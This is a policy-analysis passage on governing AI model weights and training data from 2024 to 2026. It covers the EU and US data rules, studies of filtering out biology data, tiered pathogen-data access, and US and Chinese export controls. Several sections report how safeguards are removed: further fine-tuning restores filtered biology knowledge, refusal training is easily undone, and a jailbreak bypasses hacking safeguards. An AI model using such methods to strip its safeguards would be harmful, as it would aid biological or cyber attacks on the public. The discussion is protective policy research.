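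Defenders do not always need open weights, either. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. This arrangement keeps the model away from most attackers, but it also excludes defenders the company has not selected. Hugging Face's experience suggests that such defenders may be refused help in an emergency.

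Models with released weights can also cost less to use. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and anyone who runs the weights privately has to pay for hardware.

Running a model privately also makes its users less dependent on a few suppliers. A hospital or government can keep its data in-house, and no provider can alter or withdraw the model after the hospital or government has built a service on it. Some safety research also requires the weights, because researchers need to examine a model's internal calculations to learn how it reaches an answer. AISI staff use open models for this research.

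These gains are real but poorly measured. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of open models and relied on estimates for open-source software and open science, which may not apply here. Governments therefore have to compare widespread, hard-to-measure benefits with an uncertain risk of serious misuse. Nobody can recall published weights, so developers have good reason to test a model before release as an attacker would use it. Such a test does not settle how much risk would justify keeping the weights private.

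## 2024 to 2026: rules and experiments on training data

Because refusal training is easy to undo, some developers have left information about dangerous biology out of their training data, and researchers have measured how much protection this gives. Governments have done much less, and most of their data rules are meant to protect privacy, copyright, or economic and national security. These rules limit what a model can do only incidentally, if at all.

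### The European summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires a public summary of training content, even for open models. The European Commission issued a standard form for the summary on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the form a "common minimal baseline" for public information.

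The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) is a form that providers must fill in before putting a model on the European market. Providers first identify themselves and the model, then give the types of data and their overall size. For text, they only have to choose a size band, and the top band is anything over 10 trillion tokens. The worked example, with 15 trillion, would fall into the same band as a model trained on 40 trillion. Providers then describe their sources, such as public datasets, scraped websites, customers' data and machine-written text. Large companies list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken.

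The form is mainly for people whose work or personal details may be in the data. MLex's *AI providers get new EU template to disclose content* (2025) lists data subjects and rights holders among the intended readers. A novelist might discover that a developer had scraped a site hosting her books, and then complain or sue. A biosecurity official would learn far less, because the summary might list a website of scientific papers but wouldn't show which papers the developer used or whether it had removed those on dangerous viruses. Providers must describe how they removed illegal content, but virology papers are generally legal.

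Under this duty, a provider can train on any lawful material as long as it describes the material afterwards. The Act's separate technical documentation also covers how the provider selected and filtered its data, but many open models are exempt from it.

### The American rule on bulk personal data

The United States prohibits some transfers of data. In February 2024 President Biden ordered the Justice Department to stop certain countries from obtaining Americans' personal data in bulk. The department's rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), took effect on 8 April 2025 as Part 202 of Title 28 of the federal regulations. Enforcement began on 8 July after a 90-day grace period, according to Health Law Advisor's *DOJ's Final Rule on Bulk Data Transfers*.

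The rule names six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also covers companies based in those countries or at least half owned by them. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Issues Final Rule to Address Urgent National Security Risks*, a fact sheet, gives the volumes above which the rule applies:

| Type of data | Limit |
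|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other "omic" data, such as records of a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face images | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | 10,000 people |
| Certain personal identifiers, such as social security numbers | 100,000 people |

The limits apply to the total over 12 months, including anonymous or encrypted data. An American company that sold 60 people's genomes to a laboratory in Beijing in March and 50 more in October would cross the first limit. If a dataset mixes several types of data, the lowest of their limits applies.

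Above these limits, Americans may not sell the data to anyone the rule covers. They may hire a covered company to process most types of data if they meet security requirements, but they may not give it access to bulk genomic or other omic data. An American hospital could let a Chinese contractor handle 20,000 patients' health records under those requirements, but not if the records included 101 genomes. Data brokers that sell to buyers in other countries must include a contract term that bars those buyers from reselling the data to a country of concern.

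Occidental College's *DOJ Sensitive Data Rule*, a notice to the college's staff, says the rule "functions like an export control". The rule mainly targets espionage, blackmail and the tracking of soldiers and officials. In its reasoning, the Justice Department treats AI chiefly as a tool for analysing the data, although the fact sheet also quotes a congressional committee's claim that China collects data on Americans to advance its AI goals. China's limits on exporting "important data" also rest on national security and economic grounds.

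The American rule may keep some medical training data from Chinese developers, but it does little about biological weapons, because it covers data linked to people and not virus genomes. It also exempts work under US government grants and anything lawfully available in open-access repositories. A laboratory in Beijing could therefore download human genomes that it could not legally buy. Export controls similarly exclude published software.

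### Training a model without dangerous text

Neither rule requires a developer to leave anything out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of doing so. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens. By the usual formula, each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly one four-hundredth of the compute in the worked example.

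The researchers trained one model on all the documents. For the others, they searched each document for terms associated with dual-use biology and flagged any that contained at least two. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which was 8% to 9% of the total. A milder version used a small language model to review flagged documents in the last phase of training, and removed about 5% of the documents in that phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

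The researchers then tested the models on background knowledge related to biological weapons. The questions are deliberately harmless, and many are easy to guess. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that does not show the options, on which the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

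The team then trained the filtered models on the kind of text it had removed. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, these models had not caught up with the unfiltered one. By comparison, safeguards that developers add after the main phase of training typically fail within several hundred steps.

The attack was still small, taking about 17 hours on two chips and 0.06% of the original training compute. Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute would have used 18 times as many tokens. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands, but they think good data would be harder to obtain than computing power. The collection they used and its exam had cost more than $200,000 to make. Their argument is reasonable for specialised data that few people hold, but weaker for material that anyone can collect from the web, where the main expense is finding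 and sorting it.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it. The researchers asked 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, each with and without the relevant summary, and the filtered models did well when the summary was in the prompt. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore make up for some of what it never learned. The researchers reply that a person with the same search engine could find the paper without the model, though a beginner might still need help understanding it.

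A second safeguard, called circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics. It made the models worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text. The ability to use supplied text can be an advantage in a closed model, because the provider could train the model without the dangerous material and connect it to a restricted library only for scientists the provider has vetted.

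These results may not carry over to frontier models. The test models were small and not competitive even for their size, and the exam tested factual knowledge rather than laboratory skill. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology in its training data. Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour, since other researchers found that removing toxic text did not reliably make models safer.

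The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that filtering could put a developer at a commercial disadvantage, because it would have to exclude large amounts of data while the most competitive models use everything available. The Deep Ignorance models showed no measurable loss outside biology, but a company selling a model to biologists might care about even a small loss within it. Several large developers say they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

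### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Evo 2's developers used the same approach in practice for their DNA model, which has published weights. They left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. According to Euronews (2026), they wanted to "preempt the use of Evo for the development of bioweapons".

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exclusion left Evo 2 performing poorly on tasks involving viruses that infect humans. ESM3, a protein model, also did worse on viruses after its developers left viral proteins out of its training data.

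Some of the same researchers later tested how durable the exclusion was by training Evo 2 further on the kind of data its developers had left out. The model regained some of the missing ability. The tests measured how well it made predictions about viruses, which is much easier than designing a virus that works. Even so, the results suggest that the exclusion gives limited protection once the weights are public and the data is available elsewhere.

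This result looks worse for filtering than the one in Deep Ignorance, but the two studies used different kinds of model and measured different things. Both studies found that a model's abilities depend heavily on its training data. How long a model stays ignorant of the filtered material probably depends on how easily someone can obtain what the developer left out.

Developers also choose their exclusions without official guidance. Biden's revoked order set a lower reporting threshold for biological models but did not specify which data their developers should avoid. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University says that without expert guidance, some developers have to make their best guess.

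### Public text and new laboratory data

It is too late to withhold most text already on the web. Search engines, archives and AI developers have copied it, and many copies are in private collections that no regulator can find. Even if a paper is deleted, the same facts remain in textbooks, reviews and lecture notes. Much of this material also has ordinary uses, since a student of vaccines and a would-be attacker may need the same chapter on how viruses reproduce.

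Producing new laboratory data means running experiments, which takes equipment, trained staff and often a grant, so a government or funder can identify many of the people involved and set conditions before the work begins. The data can also be hard to replace. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of part of the National Academies' report, notes that well-curated datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Much of the data that future biological models would need may therefore still be uncollected.

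In this respect new data resembles enriched uranium, except that a single leaked copy can supply everyone.

American export law already covers some unpublished biological research. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that the "deemed export" rule applies to confidential methods for producing certain pathogens, so a company may need a licence to share them with a foreign colleague. Published information is exempt, so the law does not restrict AI developers' access to methods that scientists have published.

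The restriction on private sharing can also hinder safety work. Companies that test whether a model could help make a biological weapon often rely on foreign specialists. Commerce Department rules let the companies share many kinds of biological information with citizens of Australia Group countries without a licence. Approval in other cases can take a month or more, but companies try to finish their tests within weeks.

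### Tiered access to pathogen data

In February 2026, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, an article in *Science*, proposed that governments and funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data. Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the proposal. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a less specific endorsement, in which an international group of that size supported data controls in general at a conference for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

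Bloomfield and colleagues set out the scheme in detail. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from it:

| Level | What the data covers | Main condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Proof of identity |
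| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than known natural ones | Screening in advance |

For the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system that holds the data. A scientist sends in a program, the system runs it on the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, to study patient records without receiving copies. If someone trained a model on the most hazardous data, the model's weights would also stay inside the system. Nobody has yet shown that this works for very large training runs, which would need secure access to far more chips.

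The rules would cover only new data and would apply to private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to turn the broad levels into specific definitions. Scientists would classify their own projects before collecting data, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. Until Congress acts, funders such as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) could impose similar conditions on their grants.

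If the scheme worked, it could make open weights less risky, because a developer could publish a model trained without the sensitive data and users would find it harder to add the missing knowledge. It would come too late for data that is already public, as with the viruses left out of Evo 2.

Other proposals extend tiered access to AI tools. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would tier access to the models themselves, with checks on users that depend on how dangerous a tool is. CEPI, an international funder of vaccine research, plans tiered access to both data and tools on its own pandemic-preparedness platform. Controls on data can still help after a model's weights become public, when controls on access to the tool no longer work.

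### Objections from open science

Open data is most valuable in an outbreak. In January 2020 scientists posted the genome of the new coronavirus online, and companies began designing vaccines within days. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, points out that the case for restricting such data is also strongest then, and calls for exceptions that take effect quickly.

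Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. This would help once officials recognise the outbreak, which may take weeks. Scientists would also want earlier data on related viruses, which might still be restricted. Approving vaccine researchers in advance would reduce the delay, but it would not help an unknown laboratory with a good idea.

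Access systems also tend to be slow. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves cite complaints that some NIH committees controlling human genetic data take months to answer, that their decisions can seem arbitrary, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. The proposed deadlines and appeals would address these faults if somebody paid for enough staff. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an earlier University of Virginia post, raises doubts about whether academics have enough incentive to take part and about who would pay for upkeep. Universities reward researchers for publishing data that others use, and grants usually end long before an access system can close.

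Restrictions could also exclude scientists in poorer countries. The *Science* article, as quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), says governments should prevent this. But if an American board decides who may see the data, foreign applicants it refuses will have much the same complaint that developing countries make about the Australia Group.

In the United States, a mandatory rule might also face a free-speech challenge. Stopping a privately funded scientist from publishing results looks like the prior restraint in Bernstein's encryption case, although the proposed deadlines and appeals would address part of the judges' objection. Conditions on grants are probably easier to defend, but they would not bind companies that pay for their own research.

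The scheme places its tightest controls on experiments that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, because its designers doubt that models can predict behaviour well from genetic sequences alone. That assumption may prove wrong, and the designers acknowledge that some models already predict aspects of viral fitness from sequences. If such models improve enough, the public sequence databases will supply much of what the upper levels are meant to protect. Yassif, of the American non-profit NTI, considers it unresolved whether controls can cover only human pathogen data or must extend to other biological data. Wider controls would affect many more scientists with no connection to dangerous viruses.

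No single country can make the scheme work for long, because data published anywhere is available everywhere. Most of the data in the upper levels comes from the United States, according to Lawfare's summary of a discussion with some of the scheme's designers. If so, American rules could have a considerable effect at first, though other countries could produce similar data later.

The Fifth Circuit accepted the argument, in a case about gun files, that a government can allow publication later but cannot undo it. The same argument supports starting with a small set of data. Delay still has a drawback, because the withheld data might have led to a vaccine or treatment. Delay is easier to justify for the few datasets at the top of the scheme than for BDL-1, which covers ordinary virus sequences.

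American officials already face this choice with the government's own data. The Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in late 2025, aims to train AI systems on very large scientific datasets. In a memo on federal biological data, Judd (2026) supports opening more of it but warns that records that are harmless on their own can reveal a pathogen's characteristics when combined. Judd recommends building access controls into the shared system.

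## 2026: the United States and China apply export controls to models

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments tried to control finished models through export law. In June the United States required a licence before any foreigner could use two closed models, and in October China proposed licences for sending the weights of its largest models abroad. Neither government imposed a general ban on publishing weights, and they disagreed on whether using a model over a network counts as exporting it.

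### Anthropic's shutdown in June

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person. This included foreigners inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), the department cited a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting past the models' safeguards against hacking.

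Customers used both models over the network and never received the weights. Blocking connections from abroad would not have satisfied the order, which also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a Canadian on a student visa in Boston. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans.

Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the first American use of export controls on an AI model instead of on chips. That is true in practice, because a January 2025 control on closed weights, ECCN 4E091, was never enforced. They also argue that a ban on foreigners denies most engineers at American laboratories access to their own models, since up to 70% of technical staff at the leading ones were born abroad. This overstates the effect, because many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, whom export law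 does not treat as foreign. The ban could still have excluded many employees on temporary visas.

The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised it as a model that any company in any country could run on its own hardware. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser consider these competitors' announcements responses to the order. The advertising may well have been a response, but Z.ai must have started training GLM-5.2 before the order.

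The department had reversed its decision by 1 July, so the suspension of Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that the restrictions on both models ended. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the administration had meanwhile extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

### Whether using a model is an export

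American law can treat showing information to a foreigner as a "deemed export", but that rule covers technology and source code. Someone who asks Claude to repair a program receives an answer, not the weights, the software that runs them or the method used to train them. On this view, the exchange transfers nothing on a control list.

A practical argument for the department's position is that an intruder can direct a skilled hacking model through a web browser without having its weights. A rule that controlled only the weights would not address this danger, because keeping them in America would not protect the victim.

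However, the department had acted for years as if access were not an export. Its Bureau of Industry and Security had long treated rented computing power as outside its rules, and the bureau's 2025 control on closed weights let foreign customers keep paying to use the models. It would have been strange to restrict exports of the weights but leave access free if access already needed a licence.

A narrower theory is easier to defend. If a model explains an unpublished method for making a controlled item, the answer could be controlled technology, and sending it to a foreigner could be an export. That would justify requiring a licence for such answers but not for the whole model, because most of what people ask for, such as help with a letter or a spreadsheet, would not be covered. Withdrawing the order did not settle which of these theories is correct.

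### Why the order could not have reached published weights

The June order worked because Anthropic controlled every copy of the models that customers were using. It turned them off after receiving the department's letter. If Anthropic had published the weights a week earlier, the exemption for published information would have put them outside the export regulations, and the company could not have disabled the copies on other people's machines.

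Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. One could be the period before publication, while the developer holds the only copies. To control weights then, the Commerce Department would have to narrow its exemption for published information, as it did in 2020 for gun files that are ready to load into a 3D printer. Those files are a small class with an obvious function, whereas a rule for weights would have to define which models are dangerous enough to need permission. It would probably also face the free-speech objections that Bernstein raised about encryption code.

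Chips are another possible point of control, because published weights still need hardware to run. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 25 of them. This keeps the largest models off home computers but is a weak barrier to an organised group. The American threshold for remote access by Chinese companies is equal to 758 H100s, enough to hold about 30 copies. Chip controls can therefore limit how many copies of a large open model a buyer runs, but they are unlikely to stop a determined buyer from running it at all.

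### American options on Chinese models

US export law is also poorly suited to Chinese models, because it mainly governs what leaves the United States. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on its Entity List, so Americans need a licence to send it controlled goods and technology. The listing does not forbid anyone from downloading the company's GLM models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Z.ai now offers its products through American cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services.

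Several federal agencies and states have banned DeepSeek's app from official devices, which protects their own data but does not restrict private users. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a much broader bill to ban imports of AI technology developed in China.

The Commerce Department has a separate power over foreign technology that it considers a security risk. In 2024 it used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Cutting users off from the company was effective because antivirus programs soon become useless without updates, but downloaded model weights keep working without their developer. A ban on hosting Chinese models would affect more people than a ban on downloading them, since cloud companies are easy to find and fine, but it would not apply to servers outside the United States.

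Such a ban would also be open to legal challenge, because the emergency law behind it does not let the President regulate imports of "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied on that exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A publisher could argue that the exception covers weights too, although they are less obviously informational than videos.

Sanctions on a specific developer would avoid some of these problems if officials based them on how the company trained its model, for instance by secretly distilling American models. The Straits Times lists possible American sanctions among the Chinese AI industry's worries. A sanctioned company could lose its American customers and suppliers, but sanctions would not remove any weights it had already released. The US government could also require businesses to disclose when a product runs on a Chinese model. Disclosure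 would help a bank or hospital judge its own risks, but it would not stop an attacker from downloading the same model.

### What China proposed to control

China also began to regulate the same models. Its main instrument is the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which the commerce ministry has revised several times since 2001. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the July 2025 edition, the catalogue bans the export of some technologies and requires a licence for a much longer list of others. China added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American business.

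By July 2026 the ministry was consulting large AI and chip companies about new controls, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). On 16 October the ministry and the science ministry jointly published a draft, Announcement 48, that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI entries.

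Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by an American law firm, describes the contents of both groups. The bans cover:

- AI that writes malicious code and disguises it, if it meets set performance levels and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems
- high-performance AI agents used in those same sensitive settings
- large models offered as services after training on China's "core data", the most sensitive legal category
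- certain systems for checking whether media are genuine

The licence requirements cover the core technology of the largest models, many agent technologies, some chip designs, and methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips in one cluster. They also cover AI that helps people find software flaws. In this area the draft bans only technology made for attacks, perhaps because defenders also need to find flaws. The draft combines lists with a limited test of purpose, since some bans depend on where a system is meant to operate.

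The ministry says it wants to stop misuse and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, says the aims are to protect valuable intellectual property and the state. The details fit this reading. The ban on malicious code addresses a danger to the public, but chip designs and training methods are listed mainly because they are commercially valuable and hard to copy.

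### Compute, size or rank

For large models, the draft controls weights, intermediate saved versions, source code, architecture, and methods for making training and inference more efficient. A licence is required if the model meets any one of the following tests:

- it took at least 10^26 floating-point operations to train
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain abilities at the time of export

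The compute threshold is the same as in Biden's revoked order and California's law. ChinaTalk reports that, as of 20 October, no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached it. The highest estimate was about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models had more than two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

The size test can catch mixtures of experts that the compute test misses. Take a model with two trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, trained on 20 trillion tokens:

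C = 6 × 5 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 6% of the compute threshold. The developer would have to train the same model on 333 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. Comparing it with two other hypothetical models shows how differently the tests work:

| Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Test met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | Size |
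| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Compute |
| 1.9 trillion | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | Neither |

A model just under the size threshold would probably perform almost as well as one just over it, so a developer could avoid the size test by making a model slightly smaller. ChinaTalk points out this weakness but still considers total size much better than compute for identifying the most advanced Chinese models. Both tests miss small models trained unusually well.

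The ranking test could cover such a model and, unlike a fixed number, adjusts as the technology advances, but it is also the hardest test to apply. By ChinaTalk's reading, the draft refers to rankings by leading test organisations and large industrial platforms, and counts overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency. It does not specify which ranking applies. A model might come eighth in one and fifteenth in another, or fall out of the top ten between the signing of a contract and delivery. A high rank also does not necessarily indicate danger, since a model could qualify by being popular or efficient to train.

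### How "important data" enters the draft

Chinese law has a category of "important data", which the country's internet regulator defines broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Press accounts disagree about how the draft uses this category. According to The Straits Times, a model needs a licence if it was trained on important data and also has either two trillion parameters or a top-ten rank.

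Both law firms instead treat training on important data as a separate reason to require a licence, and KSL's account also lists the size and ranking tests without any condition about data. This reading is much more likely to be right, because the lawyers went through the draft entry by entry and described conditions that apply only to the data test. Under it, a two-trillion-parameter model trained entirely on ordinary web pages would need a licence, whereas under the newspaper's reading the model would fall outside the size test. The law firms' reading would also require a licence for a model a hundredth of that size if its developer had used important data.

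According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a model is excluded from the data test in two cases. The first is if the important data was lawfully available to the public. The second is if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the total and did not substantially improve the model's usefulness for core research in the field concerned, the developer took security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. If officials measured the share in tokens, 0.1% of 20 trillion tokens would be 20 billion. An excluded model would still have to pass the other tests.

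This is an unusual control on training data. China already restricts sending important data abroad, but the new entry would apply to a model trained on the data even if every original record stayed in the country. Outsiders would find it hard to enforce because nobody can recover a complete list of training documents from a model's weights, so officials would mostly depend on the developer's own records.

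### Services, foreign servers and first publication

The ministry's published answers, which the news site IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces, explain how the licence requirement would apply to different ways of reaching foreign users. For a model that meets one of the tests, they come to this:

| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment once the catalogue takes effect |
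|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app or programming interface | Not an export of the model |
| Puts a lightweight version on phones or other devices | Not an export of the model |
| Runs the model on its own servers abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Gives a foreign customer the weights | Export that needs a licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Export, with an automatic licence available |

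The Chinese rule covers the model file, whereas the American order covered access to the model's capabilities. A customer in Brazil could use a Chinese model over the network without an export licence, but would have needed an American licence to use Fable 5 in June. The Chinese approach suits a government that wants its companies to earn money abroad without giving away their technology, but it does not stop a foreign rival from distilling a model through the service.

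None of the AI entries would cover technology already in the public domain through open release or a scientific paper. The United States has a similar exemption for published information. However, an American developer can post unclassified weights online without permission, while a Chinese developer of a restricted model would first have to apply for a licence, even if the ministry promises to grant it almost at once.

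Even if an automatic licence turns out to be a formality, officials would learn about a release before it happened, and they could later slow the procedure down without a new law. Akin notes that the ministry has not published all the details of these easier procedures. The automatic licence applies only to restricted technologies, so a developer could not use it to publish something on the banned list, such as a new system for generating malicious code.

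### Registration and the first releases under it

The public could comment until 15 November, and the bans and licence requirements take effect only when the ministries issue the final catalogue. From the day of the announcement until the final catalogue is in force, anyone exporting a listed technology must register with the ministry beforehand, including for exports already under way on 16 October. 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists what exporters must report, including the recipient, country, intended use and expected price.

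Registration applies when a company sells a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk connects the rule on foreign control to Manus, a Chinese AI company that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal being reversed. Under the new catalogue, officials could require an export licence for such a sale even if the company has already moved abroad.

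The form also covers exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk thinks this may refer to open release, which has no buyer to name. Developers seem to have registered as a precaution. A social media account run by China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and licensing abroad, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. If so, registration took less than a week. The broadcaster had an interest in making the rules look easy to follow, and officials may have handled two prominent companies faster than they would a small one.

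The draft gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules are final, because anything already public will be exempt. In the following weeks, Tencent and Moonshot released models with reduced hacking abilities, while Alibaba kept the weights of its newest Qwen private. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, because customers have to pay for a model they cannot download. In September it had announced plans for models of five to ten trillion parameters, far above the size threshold.

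### The case for and against restricting open weights

The main argument for restricting the most capable weights is that their release cannot be undone. Anthropic could turn off Fable 5 while officials investigated a suspected jailbreak, but Z.ai could not do the same with GLM-5.3. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose export controls on models, concede that a model with strong hacking skills could give an attacker real advantages against banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed.

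They object mainly that refusing access makes customers look elsewhere. They report that the Chinese share of token traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. They add that national AI projects in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates now build on Qwen. These figures show that Chinese open models have become serious alternatives, but an order that came in June 2026 cannot have caused most of the rise. OpenRouter's customers also like to switch between models, so they may not be typical of large companies that buy directly from a developer.

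A related claim is that restrictions push people towards settings where nobody supervises them. This is persuasive for restrictions on closed services. If a foreign engineer loses access to Claude and downloads GLM instead, no provider can notice if someone in the office later misuses it. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 for a similar reason after its break-in. The claim is weaker for limits on publishing new weights. Some users would keep running older open models, which are no better supervised but usually less capable, and others would pay for a closed service that monitors them.

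Restrictions on open weights would probably hurt poorer countries more than rich ones. A university in a country with few advanced chips cannot train a large model, but it might be able to run a published one and adapt it to a local language. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen two days after the June order. If the best weights became unavailable, these users would depend on foreign companies that could raise prices, or withdraw service at a government's request. The Chinese ministry appeals to this concern when it promises easier exports for capacity-building among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

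The argument resembles developing countries' complaint about nuclear and chemical suppliers, and it has the same limits. Developing countries also have hospitals and power grids to protect, often with few security staff, so they may suffer more than rich countries if published models make attacks easier. A sensible restriction would apply only to models with a demonstrated dangerous ability and leave unrestricted the many weaker models that are good enough for translation or teaching.

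One country acting alone would gain little. If the United States forbade its companies to publish strong models, users could download Chinese ones that are only months behind the best closed models. Likewise, if China began reviewing licence applications that it now approves automatically, users could download the models that American companies still published. But very few laboratories can produce such models, and most are in these two countries, so restrictions by both would delay the spread of a new ability for longer than restrictions by either alone.

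Graylin and Rosenwasser would rather regulate models at home than limit who can use them abroad. They point out that China requires a security assessment and registration before a company offers an AI service to the public, and that this requirement has not stopped the industry, with more than 700 models having gone through the process by the end of 2025. They also note that in June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, endorsed binding tests before release, with government power to block unsafe models. An American order of 2 June set up a voluntary 30-day review of models' hacking abilities.

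Testing before release works well for closed services, because the provider can later correct faults that the tests missed. For open weights, it helps only if a bad result can prevent or delay publication. China's assessment applies to public services and does not necessarily cover a file posted for download, while the American review depends on the developer's consent. Even a mandatory 30-day review would be only about twice as long as Z.ai's delay in publishing GLM-5.3, and would still be too short for most organisations to replace outdated systems.

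## 2024 to 2026: what AI agreements and draft treaties cover

National rules on weights have limited effect because people anywhere can download a model once a company publishes it in one country. Since 2024 governments have drawn up one AI treaty and signed several joint declarations. These deal mostly with how people use AI and how companies test it, and none sets a specific limit on chips, published weights or the subject matter of training data. Researchers have drafted stricter agreements, which focus on chips and large training runs.

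### One treaty and two summit declarations

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and where appropriate they must require tests before a system's first use. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet available to users.

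The convention sets no conditions on buying chips or publishing weights. Its data rules protect privacy, so they are more likely to keep a patient's records out of a training set than a paper on a dangerous virus.

International AI summits have produced only voluntary declarations, and these have moved away from safety. MeriTalk contrasts the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which had 28 signatories and focused heavily on AI safety, with the 2026 New Delhi Declaration, which stresses "industry-led voluntary measures".

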